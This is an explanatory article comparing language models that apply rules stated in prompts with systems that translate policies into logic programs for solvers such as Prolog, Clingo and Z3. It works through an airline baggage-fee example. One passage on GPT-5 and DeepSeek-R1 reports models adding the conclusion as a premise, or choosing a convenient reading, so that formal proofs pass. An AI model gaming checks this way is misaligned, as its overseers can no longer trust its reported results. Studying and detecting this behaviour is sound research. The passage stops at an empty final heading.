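# Logic Programs Written by Language Models Compared with Rules Stated in Prompts

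## Two ways to have a language model apply rules

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can apply written rules to a case in two ways. With *rules in the prompt*, the model receives the case and the rules in ordinary language as its prompt, or input text, and works out the answer itself. With *translate-and-solve*, the model rewrites the text as a formal program, and separate software computes the answer from that program. Researchers have tried both designs on logic puzzles, tax law, airline fees and company policies, and neither has consistently done better.

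### Applying a rule to a case

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering*, call applying laws to cases "statutory reasoning" and explain why it differs from most reading tasks for computers. A language model gets much of its knowledge from repetition across huge amounts of text, but a law states its content once, and whoever applies it must follow that one statement exactly.

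Humbler rules work the same way. Suppose an airline has this baggage policy:

1. The first checked bag costs $40.
2. Gold members check it free.
3. Rule 2 does not apply to Basic fares.
4. A bag over 50 pounds adds $100.

An agent asks what to charge a gold member on "our cheapest ticket" who is checking one 24-kilogram bag. The airline's cheapest ticket is its Basic fare, so rule 3 takes away the free bag and the $40 fee in rule 1 applies. The bag weighs 52.9 pounds, so rule 4 adds $100, for a total of $140. Someone who misses the exception in rule 3 would get $100, and someone who compares 24 with the 50-pound limit without converting units would get $40.

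*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) separates the two jobs that such a case combines. One is understanding the question and how it maps onto the policy, such as recognising that "our cheapest ticket" means Basic and that 24 kilograms must be converted to pounds. The other is drawing the inference, which here means letting rule 3 cancel rule 2 and then adding up what is left. You can't always tell from a wrong answer which job went wrong. The $100 answer could come from a reader who didn't realise the ticket was Basic, or from one who knew that but forgot rule 3.

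Real rules are much more complicated. Holzenberger and colleagues simplified nine sections of the US tax code and still found 50 provisions with an exception or a substitution, 55 that require arithmetic and 62 that refer to time. In 44 subsections, the text relies on another section without naming it, as when one section uses the term "taxable income" and another defines it.

Some rules also require judgement. The weight of a bag is a matter of fact, but applying a content policy may involve deciding whether a message is meant to cause harm. Nair and colleagues treat these as two ends of a spectrum. At the judgement end, nearly all the difficulty is in understanding the case. Once someone has decided that the message is meant to cause harm, a person or a program has very little left to infer.

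### Facts, rules and the software that runs them

A *predicate* is a named property or relation, such as being a gold member or being the parent of someone. A *fact* is a statement that a predicate holds of something. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) gives the example `Age(Peter, 31)`, which means that Peter is 31. A *rule* is a statement that if certain facts hold, another fact holds too. A *logic program* is a set of facts and rules written in a formal language, and a *query* is a question put to the program.

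Here are a fact, a rule and a query for the baggage case in Prolog, the best-known language of this kind:

```
gold_member(traveller).
free_first_bag(P) :- gold_member(P), not(basic_fare(P)).
?- fee(traveller, Amount).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and the capital `P` stands for any passenger. So the second line gives a passenger a free first bag if they are a gold member and do not have a Basic fare, which combines rules 2 and 3 of the policy. The third line is a query for the amount the traveller owes. A full program would need a few more lines to define `fee`.

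A *solver*, such as SWI-Prolog, is software that uses fixed procedures to derive what follows from a logic program. Prolog works backwards from the query. To show that the bag is free, it takes each condition in turn and looks for facts or further rules that establish it. The same program and query always produce the same answer.

Prolog treats `not(basic_fare(P))` as true whenever it cannot prove that the fare is Basic, a convention called *negation as failure*. This suits exceptions, because a traveller who hasn't been shown to fall under one usually doesn't. But if the program lacks the fact that the fare is Basic, the solver allows the free bag without any warning, and the total comes to $100.

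When a system gives no answer, the result is called an *abstention*. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) recorded an abstention whenever a model's Prolog program failed to run properly or was still running after ten seconds. A benchmark can score an abstention as an error or as a case passed on to a human, and a system that abstains often will look much better under the second policy.

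A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning that a model working without a solver writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When asked directly how many apples the cafeteria has, the model answered 27. When it first wrote out that 23 minus 20 is 3 and that 3 plus 6 is 9, it correctly answered 9.

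### The baggage case under each design

With rules in the prompt, the model receives the four rules and the agent's question as plain text. It might write that the cheapest ticket is a Basic fare, so gold status does not help, that the bag costs $40, and that 24 kilograms is 52.9 pounds, which adds $100. It then answers $140. The model does both jobs itself, and nothing outside it checks that it has considered rule 3 or that the sum follows from the steps.

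Under translate-and-solve, the model writes the four rules as a logic program, adds the facts of the case (gold member, Basic fare, 52.9 pounds) and writes the query. The solver returns $140. It will not skip rule 3 if that rule is in the program. But if the model enters the weight as 24 pounds, the solver will not detect the error and will return $40, the correct result for the wrong weight. If the model leaves out a bracket, the program may not run, and the agent then gets an abstention.

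A useful variant of translate-and-solve suits rules that stay the same from one case to the next. Someone encodes the policy once, by hand or with a model's help, and after that the model only has to turn each new question into facts.

### From hand-written legal programs to language models

People were putting rules into logic long before language models existed. Layman Allen argued in 1957 that symbolic logic could help lawyers draft clearer rules, and in the 1970s a program called TAXMAN applied rules of corporate tax law. A project at Imperial College London made the approach famous. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how the team turned most of a 73-page statute of 1981 into Prolog-style rules. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The complete act came to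 roughly 500 rules.

Under their rule for the opening clause, a person *x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the United Kingdom, on or after the date the act came into force, to a parent who was a citizen or settled in the country on the day of the birth. Later clauses repeatedly required changes to the rules. A provision on children whose parents marry after the birth meant that "parent" had to become "parent on a given date", and every rule that mentioned parents had to be rewritten. The team reported that whether a change was easy was largely a matter of luck.

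Negation also caused trouble. The act treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. If the program treats an unknown parent as not qualifying because it cannot prove that the parent does, it refuses citizenship, the reverse of what the act intends. Sergot and colleagues avoided this by having the program conclude that a child had no qualifying parent only when it had identified both parents and found that neither qualified.

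For vague conditions such as good character, they chose the simplest treatment, which was to assume that the condition held and attach it to the answer: Peter is a citizen, *if* he is of good character. The program got its facts by asking its user one question after another (was Peter born in the U.K.? who is his father?) rather than by reading text, so people did the understanding and the solver did only the inference. The team also suggested commercial uses, such as applying an airline's rules on refunds and changed reservations.

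Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, lists the Nationality Act project among the first and best known and notes that most of the later ones were European. The weak point was still the human labour needed to write the rules and turn each case into facts.

Two 2020 papers took opposite approaches to this. In one, Holzenberger and colleagues built a set of tax questions and translated both the statutes and the cases into Prolog by hand, using 61 basic predicates for events such as a marriage or a payment. Their program answered every question correctly. Language models at the time did poorly when given the same material as text, even after extra training on legal documents. But the Prolog program needed experts to write it and a reliable way to turn English into facts, and a small mistake could make the answer wrong. They asked whether researchers should improve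 the translation into symbols or improve models' reading until no solver is needed, and researchers still disagree about this.

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) had a model apply rules by reading them in English. They generated small sets of facts and rules in logic, computed what followed from them with a formal procedure, and translated them into simple English sentences such as "Bob is big," "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green." They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies today's language models, on these texts to judge whether a statement such as "Bob is green" was true. It reached 99% accuracy without seeing the facts and rules in logical form.

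A network trained on questions of up to three reasoning steps scored 97.6% on questions that needed five, but one trained on up to two steps scored only 37.2%. The English was artificial, mostly generated from templates, so the result showed that a network could imitate a solver on tidy rules but did not show how well it would handle a tax code.

Clark and colleagues had to train their network for the task, but Wei and colleagues showed in 2022 that a large enough general model didn't need this training. They put eight worked examples, each with its reasoning written out, into the prompt, and the model reasoned through new problems in the same way. This more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of school mathematics problems. It didn't help small models, which wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step without any examples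 in the prompt. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) describes this as the dominant practice in industry.

Language models also turned out to be good at turning English into symbols, the step that had held up the legal programs. In 2023 the first systems appeared that used a model for the translation and a solver for the inference, including Logic-LM and LINC. In their survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025) explain that the reason to leave inference to a solver is that a model makes small errors at each step of a long argument, and these grow as later steps build on them.

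### Reliability, computing cost and outside tools

Comparing the two designs requires assessing how reliable each one is, how much it costs to run, and how much it depends on software other than the model.

Reliability depends on accuracy, on whether the displayed reasoning actually led to the answer, and on what happens when the system fails. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on taxes, baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. Models that answered directly were wrong more often, while models that wrote Prolog abstained more often. Every model tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, struggled on the hardest cases. Which kind of failure is preferable depends on the setting. A taxpayer would probably rather have no figure than a wrong one, which can bring a penalty.

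The amount of computation depends mainly on how much text a model reads and writes. When the rules are in the prompt, the model rereads the entire policy for every case and may also write a long chain of thought. Writing a program takes computation too, but if the rules need encoding only once, the model can read and write little for each later case. In Nair and colleagues' system, the model that extracts the facts sees only a list of facts to look for, not the policy.

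According to Wang and colleagues, a model that reasons on its own needs no outside tools and is easy to deploy. Translate-and-solve offers reasoning that others can verify, but it requires a solver that accepts only text in exactly the right form. In their tests, the smallest models produced formulas that would not run. Larger models mostly avoided this problem, and their remaining errors came from formulas that ran but misstated the text.

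## Translating text into a logic program

Because the solver works from whatever program the model has written, most of what goes wrong with translate-and-solve goes wrong in the translation.

### The baggage policy as a program

A translator, whether a person or a model, first chooses the predicates, because every later line uses them. The baggage case needs predicates for gold membership, travel on a Basic fare and the weight of the bag. The translator then writes the facts of the case, the rules and the query, in that order. The program below encodes the complete case in answer set programming, a relative of Prolog, for the solver Clingo. Text after a `%` sign is a comment.

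```
% Facts of the case
gold_member(traveller).
basic_fare(traveller).
weight(traveller, 529).      % in tenths of a pound

% Rules of the policy
free_first_bag(P) :- gold_member(P), not basic_fare(P).
bag_fee(P, 0)     :- weight(P, _), free_first_bag(P).
bag_fee(P, 40)    :- weight(P, _), not free_first_bag(P).
surcharge(P, 100) :- weight(P, W), W > 500.
surcharge(P, 0)   :- weight(P, W), W <= 500.

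% Query
fee(P, B + S) :- bag_fee(P, B), surcharge(P, S).
#show fee/2.
```

Clingo returns `fee(traveller,140)`.

Only the first fact comes straight from the agent's question. For the other two, the translator has to recognise the Basic fare and convert the units. Clingo calculates only with whole numbers, so 52.9 pounds becomes 529 tenths of a pound and the 50-pound limit becomes 500.

Policy rule 1 sets a $40 fee with no exception for gold members, and a human reader understands that rule 2 overrides it. The program must state this explicitly, so its $40 line includes the condition `not free_first_bag(P)`. Otherwise, a gold member on a more expensive fare would have two bag fees, $0 and $40, and Clingo would return two totals. The program also needs a line that sets a surcharge of 0 for light bags. Without it, they would have no surcharge value to add and Clingo would return no fee.

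Some text needs more rearranging than this. Szeider (2026), in *ASP-Bench*, gives a puzzle in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and Alice says that Bob is a knave. The program contains no line for Alice's remark. It has two constraints instead, one ruling out that Alice and Bob are both knights and the other that they are both knaves:

```
:- knight(alice), knight(bob).
:- knave(alice), knave(bob).
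```

A line with nothing before the `:-` sign discards any solution in which all its conditions hold.

Some designers have a model take these steps one at a time. Hite, Saud and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and ASP*, found it impractical to generate a whole program at once. For a puzzle about children at a party, they first prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o for the categories involved, such as favourite animal and balloon design, which became the predicates. In further prompts, they had it list the entities, assign each one to a category and rewrite the result as facts. In the prompt for the facts, they also told it not to solve the puzzle, because it otherwise added unrequested material. A separate procedure then produced the constraints from a graph of each sentence's meaning.

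### Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM

Three systems from 2023 established the approach of having a model write the whole program. In Logic-LM, Pan and colleagues prompt the model with a description of the formal language's grammar and a few worked examples. Each formula in the examples appears next to the sentence it translates, which helps the model keep the two aligned. The formal language depends on the type of problem. After the solver runs, a third component translates its output into words. For a question about the ages of vehicles, the solver might return 1, 2 and 3 for a convertible, a tractor and a minivan, and this component would translate that into a statement that the convertible is the oldest.

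*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses a single formal language, first-order logic, which has symbols for "for every" and "there exists". The model translates each premise and the conclusion into a formula, and a theorem prover, Prover9, tries to derive the conclusion or its opposite. The result is True, False or Uncertain, or an error message if a formula is malformed. To reduce the effect of a single bad translation, *LINC* takes the most common answer from ten translations of each problem.

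*SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the third system, divides solving a problem into parsing the text, planning the steps and executing them. In a chain of thought, the model does all three. In an earlier approach, the model writes a Python program that carries out the steps in order, so it still parses and plans. With SatLM, it only parses. Given a problem that amounts to x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, with x − 2 as the quantity to find, the model writes down those three expressions. The solver Z3 then finds that x is 2 and y is 1, so the answer is 0.

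Translating text into a logic program helped most where the text did not already lay out the steps. On school mathematics problems that call for systems of equations, SatLM was right 69.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for Python programs and 46.5% for chain of thought, all with the same OpenAI model. On the wider set of school problems, it did no better than Python programs (71.8% compared with 72.7%).

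SatLM's model writes its constraints in Python syntax, which is common in training data, and copies the original sentences as comments. Ye and colleagues found that the comments made the translations more faithful to the text. Z3's errors are also more informative than a Python interpreter's. Besides invalid formulas, Z3 can detect constraints that contradict each other or allow several answers. A word-for-word translation of baggage rules 1 and 2 would set a gold member's fee to both $40 and $0, and Z3 would report that no solution exists.

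### Translating the rules once

All three systems translate both the rules and the case again for every question, which suits puzzles because their premises change each time. In the baggage program, only the three facts at the top depend on the traveller. Everything below them can become a fixed rule program, so the model only has to extract the facts.

*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) describes a system in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, turned sentences into facts, and answer set rules that the researchers wrote by hand derived answers from those facts. One set of location rules, reused across several tasks, placed objects on a grid and worked out their positions relative to one another. For a new task, the researchers changed the examples in the prompt and chose or wrote the rules that task needed.

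GPT-3 handled varied wording well. It turned both "C is directly north east of D" and "C is above D at 2 o'clock" into the fact `top_right("C", "D")`. But worked examples were not enough to make it translate clock positions reliably, which it did only when the prompt listed every translation, starting with 12 for top. Parsing a story sentence by sentence usually worked better than parsing it whole.

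On bAbI, a collection of 20 simple question-answering tasks, the combined system scored 99.99%, against 86.18% for GPT-3 with a chain of thought. On questions that required five steps of spatial reasoning, it scored 92.9% against 35%. Fact extraction was easy on these tasks, but the results don't show that it is easy in general, because the stories used few kinds of relations and the researchers knew the tasks when they wrote the rules.

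In the same group's *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Answer Set Programs* (2023), the model wrote the rules as well as the facts, but only for logic grid puzzles and with prompts designed for them. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) used no hand-written rules or task-specific prompts. The model received the problem and a short guide to Clingo's language.

A language model can also help maintain a fixed program. In *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026) used systems that answer questions about images. In one of them, the same 60 rules cover a dataset of more than 22 million questions, and only the facts about the image and the question change. When a new kind of question arises, a language model proposes additional rules, and the researchers test them on examples with known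 answers.

A fixed program makes some errors less likely. The model gets a list of predicates to fill in, so it has little chance to invent a second name for one of them. A person can also read ten lines of policy once and test them on known cases, which nobody will do for a new program written for each question. But a mistake in a fixed rule affects every case the rule applies to, and the model still has to recognise that the cheapest ticket is a Basic fare.

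### How translations go wrong

Each of the errors below could occur when a model translates the baggage case. The correct fee is $140.

| Error | In the baggage program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid syntax | `weight(traveller, 52.9).`, although Clingo does not accept decimals | No answer |
| Two names for one predicate | The fact is `basic_ticket(traveller).`, but the rule tests `basic_fare` | $100 |
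| Lost exception | `free_first_bag(P) :- gold_member(P).` | $100 |
| Unstated background | `cheapest_fare(traveller).`, with nothing to link the cheapest fare to Basic | $100 |
| Invented premise | An added rule that gold members' bags may weigh up to 70 pounds | $40 |

Only the invalid syntax stops the solver. Clingo prints a note when no line of the program defines `basic_fare`, but it still returns $100.

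*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the syntax errors that models make in first-order logic. Some are slips such as an unmatched bracket. Others come from copying English too directly, as when a model writes a university's endowment as "42.3 billion" inside a formula. Models also use one predicate with different numbers of arguments, for instance `Sees(Tiger, Mouse)` in one formula and `Sees(Mouse)` in the next. Olausson and colleagues found that this inconsistency was the most common syntax error in LINC.

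A model can lose information by packing too much into one predicate. In one LINC example, the model translated the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a Nazi German politician as `NaziGermanPolitician(HeinrichSchmidt)`. It then used a separate predicate, `German`, for the conclusion to test, that he was German. No premise connected the two predicates, so the theorem prover, Prover9, returned Uncertain.

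**Wrong quantifiers and lost conditions.** A model can also get baggage rule 2 wrong in first-order logic by choosing the wrong quantifier. The correct formula covers *every* gold member who is not on a Basic fare. If the model writes "there exists" instead, the formula means only that some such member gets a free bag, and nothing follows about this traveller. Answer set programs don't require this choice, because a rule about `P` applies to every `P`. But a model can drop a condition in either language. If it dropped the gold-member condition, every passenger without a Basic fare would get a free bag. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) includes dropped conditions in its classification, alongside reversed implications and missing premises.

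Writers often leave out facts they expect readers to know, and a translation into logic can miss them. In one LINC problem, the premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The theorem prover Prover9 could not conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the formulas did not include the fact that Harry is a person.

Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024), in *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, tried to fix this by prompting GPT-4 to reason in comments between the lines of its Prolog program. In one problem about a four-digit number, the model noted in a comment that the leftmost digit cannot be 0, since the number would then have only three digits, and added that condition to the program. Prolog then found the right number, 9821. Using text alone, GPT-4 answered 9731 after accepting that 3 is four times 1.

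**Invented premises.** A model may add a rule that sounds plausible, such as the 70-pound allowance in the table, which it could have picked up from another airline's policy. It may even add the conclusion itself. The fact `fee(traveller, 140).` would make Clingo return the right fee without applying any of the policy's rules.

Górski, Wysocki and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge into Logical Programs via LLMs*, measured how often models write code that runs but misstates the rule. In their test, ExKLoP, they asked six openly available models released in 2023 and 2024 to turn short engineering rules into Python functions. Some rules set a normal range, such as 2 to 10 hours of operation a day for a vehicle. Others compared two quantities, for instance requiring that the load on the first axle not exceed the load on the second. The researchers then ran each function on values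 that satisfied the rule and values that broke it.

For most models, 97% to 100% of the functions were free of syntax errors, but correctness varied far more. On the range rules, Llama 3 70B, the largest Llama model in the test, got 99% right, while Mistral 7B got 61% and Qwen2 7B got 37% on its first attempt. On the comparisons, Llama 3 70B got 96% right, its 8B version 83% and Gemma 7B 59%, and the other three models scored below 30%. Models often put the two quantities in the wrong order, which would turn the axle rule into its opposite. The weaker models' results show that passing a syntax check is poor evidence of a correct translation. The strong Llama results are weak evidence of how those models would handle exceptions, because these rules were much simpler than a statute or even the baggage policy.

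### LINC's mistakes compared with those of chain of thought

Translation errors matter for the comparison with rules in the prompt only if a model makes fewer or different mistakes when it reasons in English. Olausson and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on FOLIO, a set of logic problems that experts wrote in natural English. On the 182 problems left after they removed 22 faulty ones, LINC was right 72.5% of the time and chain of thought 75.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

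LINC's errors came from unstated background information, badly chosen predicates and syntax. With chain of thought, GPT-4 made different errors. It sometimes reached one conclusion in its reasoning and gave another as its answer. In one case, it wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles and then answered False, when the correct answer was Uncertain. It also made invalid deductions, such as concluding that Mike has an F1 visa because he must apply for a certain permit and students with an F1 visa must apply for one. When the argument was long or complex, it sometimes failed to find the steps that led to the conclusion.

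The two designs also differed in how willing they were to commit to an answer:

| GPT-4 on FOLIO | LINC | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Problems answered Uncertain | 57% | 41% |
| Precision: share of its True and False answers that were correct | 93% | 81% |
| Recall: share of truly True or False problems it got right | 60% | 75% |

Olausson and colleagues attribute this to information lost in translation. The formulas often left out something the English conveyed but rarely added anything false. When a needed premise is missing, the prover cannot complete the proof and returns Uncertain, so LINC misses many True or False answers but is usually right when it gives one.

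This caution depends on the formal language as well as on the translation. In first-order logic, a missing fact usually leaves the question open, but under negation as failure it can lead to a definite wrong answer, as with the missing Basic fare. A system that relies on negation as failure for its exceptions may therefore not match LINC's high precision.

The two designs also failed on mostly different problems. At least one was wrong on 74 problems, but both were wrong on only 21 of those, and 16 of the 21 turned out to be ambiguous or badly specified. Both therefore failed on only five sound problems, which suggests that combining the designs could catch many errors.

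Olausson and colleagues also had GPT-4 write formulas and then work out the answer from them itself, without a prover. They scored how similar the methods' mistakes were, with 1 meaning identical. This version scored between 0.52 and 0.56 when compared with chain of thought and with answering directly. LINC, which uses a prover, scored between 0.14 and 0.22 when compared with each of the other three methods. Using a prover therefore changed which mistakes were made much more than writing formulas did. The analysis covers one 2023 model and short problems with about five premises each.

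### Small models and newer ones

Syntax errors have become much easier to prevent since LINC, where they appeared in 38% of the translations by StarCoder+, a model with 15.5 billion parameters (adjustable numerical weights), 24% of GPT-3.5's and 13% of GPT-4's. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) has the model build each formula piece by piece as a tree, which software then turns into text. With Gemma 2 2B, a model of about 2 billion parameters, 92% of the formulas on FOLIO were syntactically valid, against 56% for a method that only restricts the model's output to the grammar.

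Thatikonda and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on translations that GPT-4o had written and Prover9 had checked for syntax. The models first list their predicates, then write the formulas using that list. This keeps the vocabulary consistent and lets a second small model correct the list before any formulas are written.

The extra training raised Qwen3 4B's execution rate on FOLIO from 6% to 60% and its overall accuracy from 3% to 40%, so about a third of the problems whose formulas ran still got a wrong answer. Splitting the work made little difference on FOLIO, but it raised the same model's accuracy from 52% to 64% on problems about made-up creatures such as a "jumpus", which were unlike the training data. Thatikonda and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not ensure that a formula captures the full meaning of its sentence.

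Larger models now translate well when the text states everything the program needs. Szeider tested an agent, a model that can run code and revise its work, on 128 problems ranging from scheduling to DNA assembly. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, could see Clingo's output, and solved every problem in every run. The same model had helped write the problems, which may have made them easier for it to read. Still, each problem had an explicit specification and a program to check the solution, and the hardest took the agent an average of 26 rounds of running code.

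Ishay and Lee tested four models trained to reason at length, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on problems that included large logic grid puzzles and unusual Sudoku variants. Before the models revised their programs, 59% of the faulty ones had syntax errors. After revision, only 18 faulty programs had syntax errors, while 127 produced a wrong solution and 104 had no solution, typically because the model had left out or misstated a constraint.

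Kim and colleagues tested whether models would distort a translation to make a proof go through. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to write up in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. When the model wrote the translation and the proof together, between 87% and 99% of the results passed the check. In that setup, the researchers found little sign of such distortion, and the models usually reported failure rather than force a proof.

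When the researchers fixed the translation first and then asked for a proof, GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the added premise was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two versions of the translation reveals such additions. A model can add premises this way only if it works on the formulas again after translating them. LINC's model never does, because the prover takes over at that point. Logic-LM sends the solver's error messages back to the model, which then revises its formulas, so it could add a premise at that stage.

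DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to catch because they came in the translation itself. One problem had a premise about someone winning in a certain place and a conclusion about winning an event held there, but the text did not explicitly equate the two. DeepSeek-R1 noted that reading the premise as a statement about the event would make the proof trivial, and it chose that reading. In another, it translated "a design by Max" with a predicate meaning that Max adores the design. A second language model that the researchers used to check translations did not detect the change.

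Legal text leaves much more unsaid than these puzzles do. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from real confidentiality agreements for Z3, telling them to match up differing terms and write out any assumptions. Translations by the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still led Z3 to the wrong answer in about a quarter of cases.

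## Formal languages and the solvers that run them

The baggage program in the previous section is written for Clingo, but a model could also write the policy for SWI-Prolog or Z3. All three would reach $140, each in a different way, but they would not all give the same answer if the agent left out the fare.

### How three kinds of solver reach an answer

To find the fee, Prolog works backwards from the rule that defines `fee`, checking its conditions from left to right. It starts with the bag fee and tries the $0 rule, which requires a free first bag, which requires gold membership and a fare other than Basic. The fare condition fails, so Prolog goes back to the last point where it had another rule to try, a step called *backtracking*, and the $40 rule succeeds. It then finds the $100 surcharge and adds the two amounts.

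Answer set programming starts with *grounding*, the subject of Kaminski and Schaub (2022), in *On the Foundations of Grounding in Answer Set Programming*. Clingo replaces each variable with the constants it could stand for. The baggage program has one passenger and one weight, so grounding leaves the three facts and these six rules:

```
free_first_bag(traveller) :- gold_member(traveller), not basic_fare(traveller).
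bag_fee(traveller, 0)     :- weight(traveller, 529), free_first_bag(traveller).
bag_fee(traveller, 40)    :- weight(traveller, 529), not free_first_bag(traveller).
surcharge(traveller, 100) :- weight(traveller, 529), 529 > 500.
fee(traveller, 100)       :- bag_fee(traveller, 0), surcharge(traveller, 100).
fee(traveller, 140)       :- bag_fee(traveller, 40), surcharge(traveller, 100).
```

The rule for light bags has dropped out because 529 is more than 500.

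Clingo then searches for a stable set of conclusions, called an *answer set*. The guide from Potassco, the project that develops Clingo, defines this as a set that satisfies the program and in which every member has a derivation that does not run in a circle. There is a mechanical test for whether a candidate set qualifies:

1. Delete every rule that has a `not` condition the candidate contradicts.
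2. Remove the `not` conditions from the rules that are left.
3. Derive everything that follows. If the result is exactly the candidate, it is an answer set.

One candidate consists of the three facts plus a $40 bag fee, a $100 surcharge and a total of $140. It includes the Basic fare, so step 1 deletes the free-bag rule. It does not include a free bag, so step 2 removes that condition from the $40 rule. The remaining rules then produce the $40 fee, the $100 surcharge and the $140 total, which matches the candidate. Another candidate, with a free bag and a total of $100, fails because step 1 deletes the only rule that could produce the free bag. Clingo doesn't test candidates one by one, and it can solve a program this simple during grounding.

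Other programs have several answer sets, such as one for each valid timetable. Clingo returns only one unless the user requests more, according to Potassco's guide. If a language model leaves out a constraint when translating a puzzle, the user may get a wrong arrangement and no sign that the program allows others.

Z3 is a satisfiability solver, so it looks for values that make every formula in a set true. To check whether a conclusion follows from some premises, a system runs Z3 on the premises twice, once with the conclusion added and once with its negation added.

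| Premises with the conclusion | Premises with its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Impossible | True |
| Impossible | Possible | False |
| Possible | Possible | Unknown |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |

If the conclusion is that the traveller owes $140, adding "the fee is not $140" to the policy and the facts leaves no possible values, so the conclusion is true. Prover9 runs the same two tests, but it combines formulas to derive new ones until it finds a proof.

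### What each language can express

| | Prolog | Clingo | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | `not` | `not` | The translator must spell them out |
| Arithmetic | Calculates from known numbers, including decimals | Whole numbers | Also solves equations with unknowns |
| "There exists" | In a rule's conditions | In conditions, or as a choice among listed options | Anywhere |
| "Unknown" answers | Not directly | With a second kind of negation | Yes, from the two tests |

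Logic programming languages are most convenient for rules with exceptions. In Z3, the translator has to write that a passenger gets a free bag if and only if they are a gold member without a Basic fare. A plain "if" leaves open whether a gold member with a Basic fare might get one for some other reason, so both $100 and $140 remain possible.

Z3 is stronger on arithmetic and could work backwards from a $140 charge to the range of weights that would produce it. Prover9 has little support for arithmetic, so a translator would have to supply the premise that 52.9 is more than 50.

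Quantifiers are the main strength of first-order logic. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam," which first-order logic can express directly. An ordinary Prolog rule can't conclude that some unnamed exam exists. Clingo can pick an exam for each student, but only from exams the program lists.

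### When the program leaves a fact out

Negation as failure in Prolog and `not` in Clingo both rest on the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything that cannot be derived from the program counts as false. A passenger list works the same way, since anyone not listed is not on the flight. First-order logic makes the *open-world assumption*, under which a statement that the premises neither prove nor refute is unknown.

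A lecture from UNSW, the University of New South Wales, illustrates the difference with a program that happens to have the same structure as baggage rules 2 and 3. With the lecture's single letters replaced by baggage terms, it reads:

```
gold.
pays_for_bag :- gold, basic.
free_bag     :- gold, not basic.
```

Nothing in the program establishes that the fare is Basic, so Prolog and Clingo conclude that the bag is free. Read as classical logic, the same lines allow either a free bag or a Basic fare with a bag charge, so whether the bag is free is unknown. In the full baggage case, Clingo returns a charge of $100 when the fare is missing, whereas Z3 would show that both $100 and $140 were possible. The agent could then ask about the fare.

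The closed-world answer is often the one the rule's writer intended. Potassco's example is a rule that a suspect with a motive is innocent unless found guilty. Some rules also depend on a list being complete. Suppose a policy lets passengers check a bag through to any city they can reach by connecting flights. Two Prolog-style rules define the reachable cities, and every other city counts as unreachable. The lecture slides *Negation*, from the University of Halle, point out that no first-order definition picks out exactly the reachable cities in every possible network.

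Clingo also lets a translator write `-basic_fare(P)`, which means that the fare is known not to be Basic, whereas `not basic_fare(P)` means only that the program cannot show that it is Basic. With the minus sign in the free-bag rule, a traveller whose fare is missing would pay $140. That is right for this traveller but would overcharge a gold member whose missing fare was a better one. An airline that cared more about losing fees than annoying customers might choose the minus sign, but the policy's wording does not determine which form to use.

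### What the solver guarantees

Any conclusion a solver returns follows from the program. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, say the benefits of this hold "given a correct formal translation". The solver's input is the program, not the policy, so it doesn't guarantee that the program matches the policy text.

The guarantee does not cover what the predicates mean. Brunello and colleagues use a formula stating that a cube is to the left of a tetrahedron. Nothing in the formula makes `Cube` mean "is a cube" rather than "is a room", and renaming the predicates `P1`, `P2` and `R` leaves the logic unchanged. Likewise, if a model wrote `p1` instead of `basic_fare` throughout the baggage program, Clingo would still return $140.

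A correct answer doesn't show that the program is correct either. A program that left out baggage rules 2 and 3 would correctly charge this traveller $40 plus $100 but overcharge the next gold member. Brunello and colleagues raise the same problem with a common way of evaluating translations, which is to check whether the formulas lead to the same conclusion as the English. The formulas can lead to that conclusion even when some of them are wrong.

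### Loops, undecidable questions and large programs

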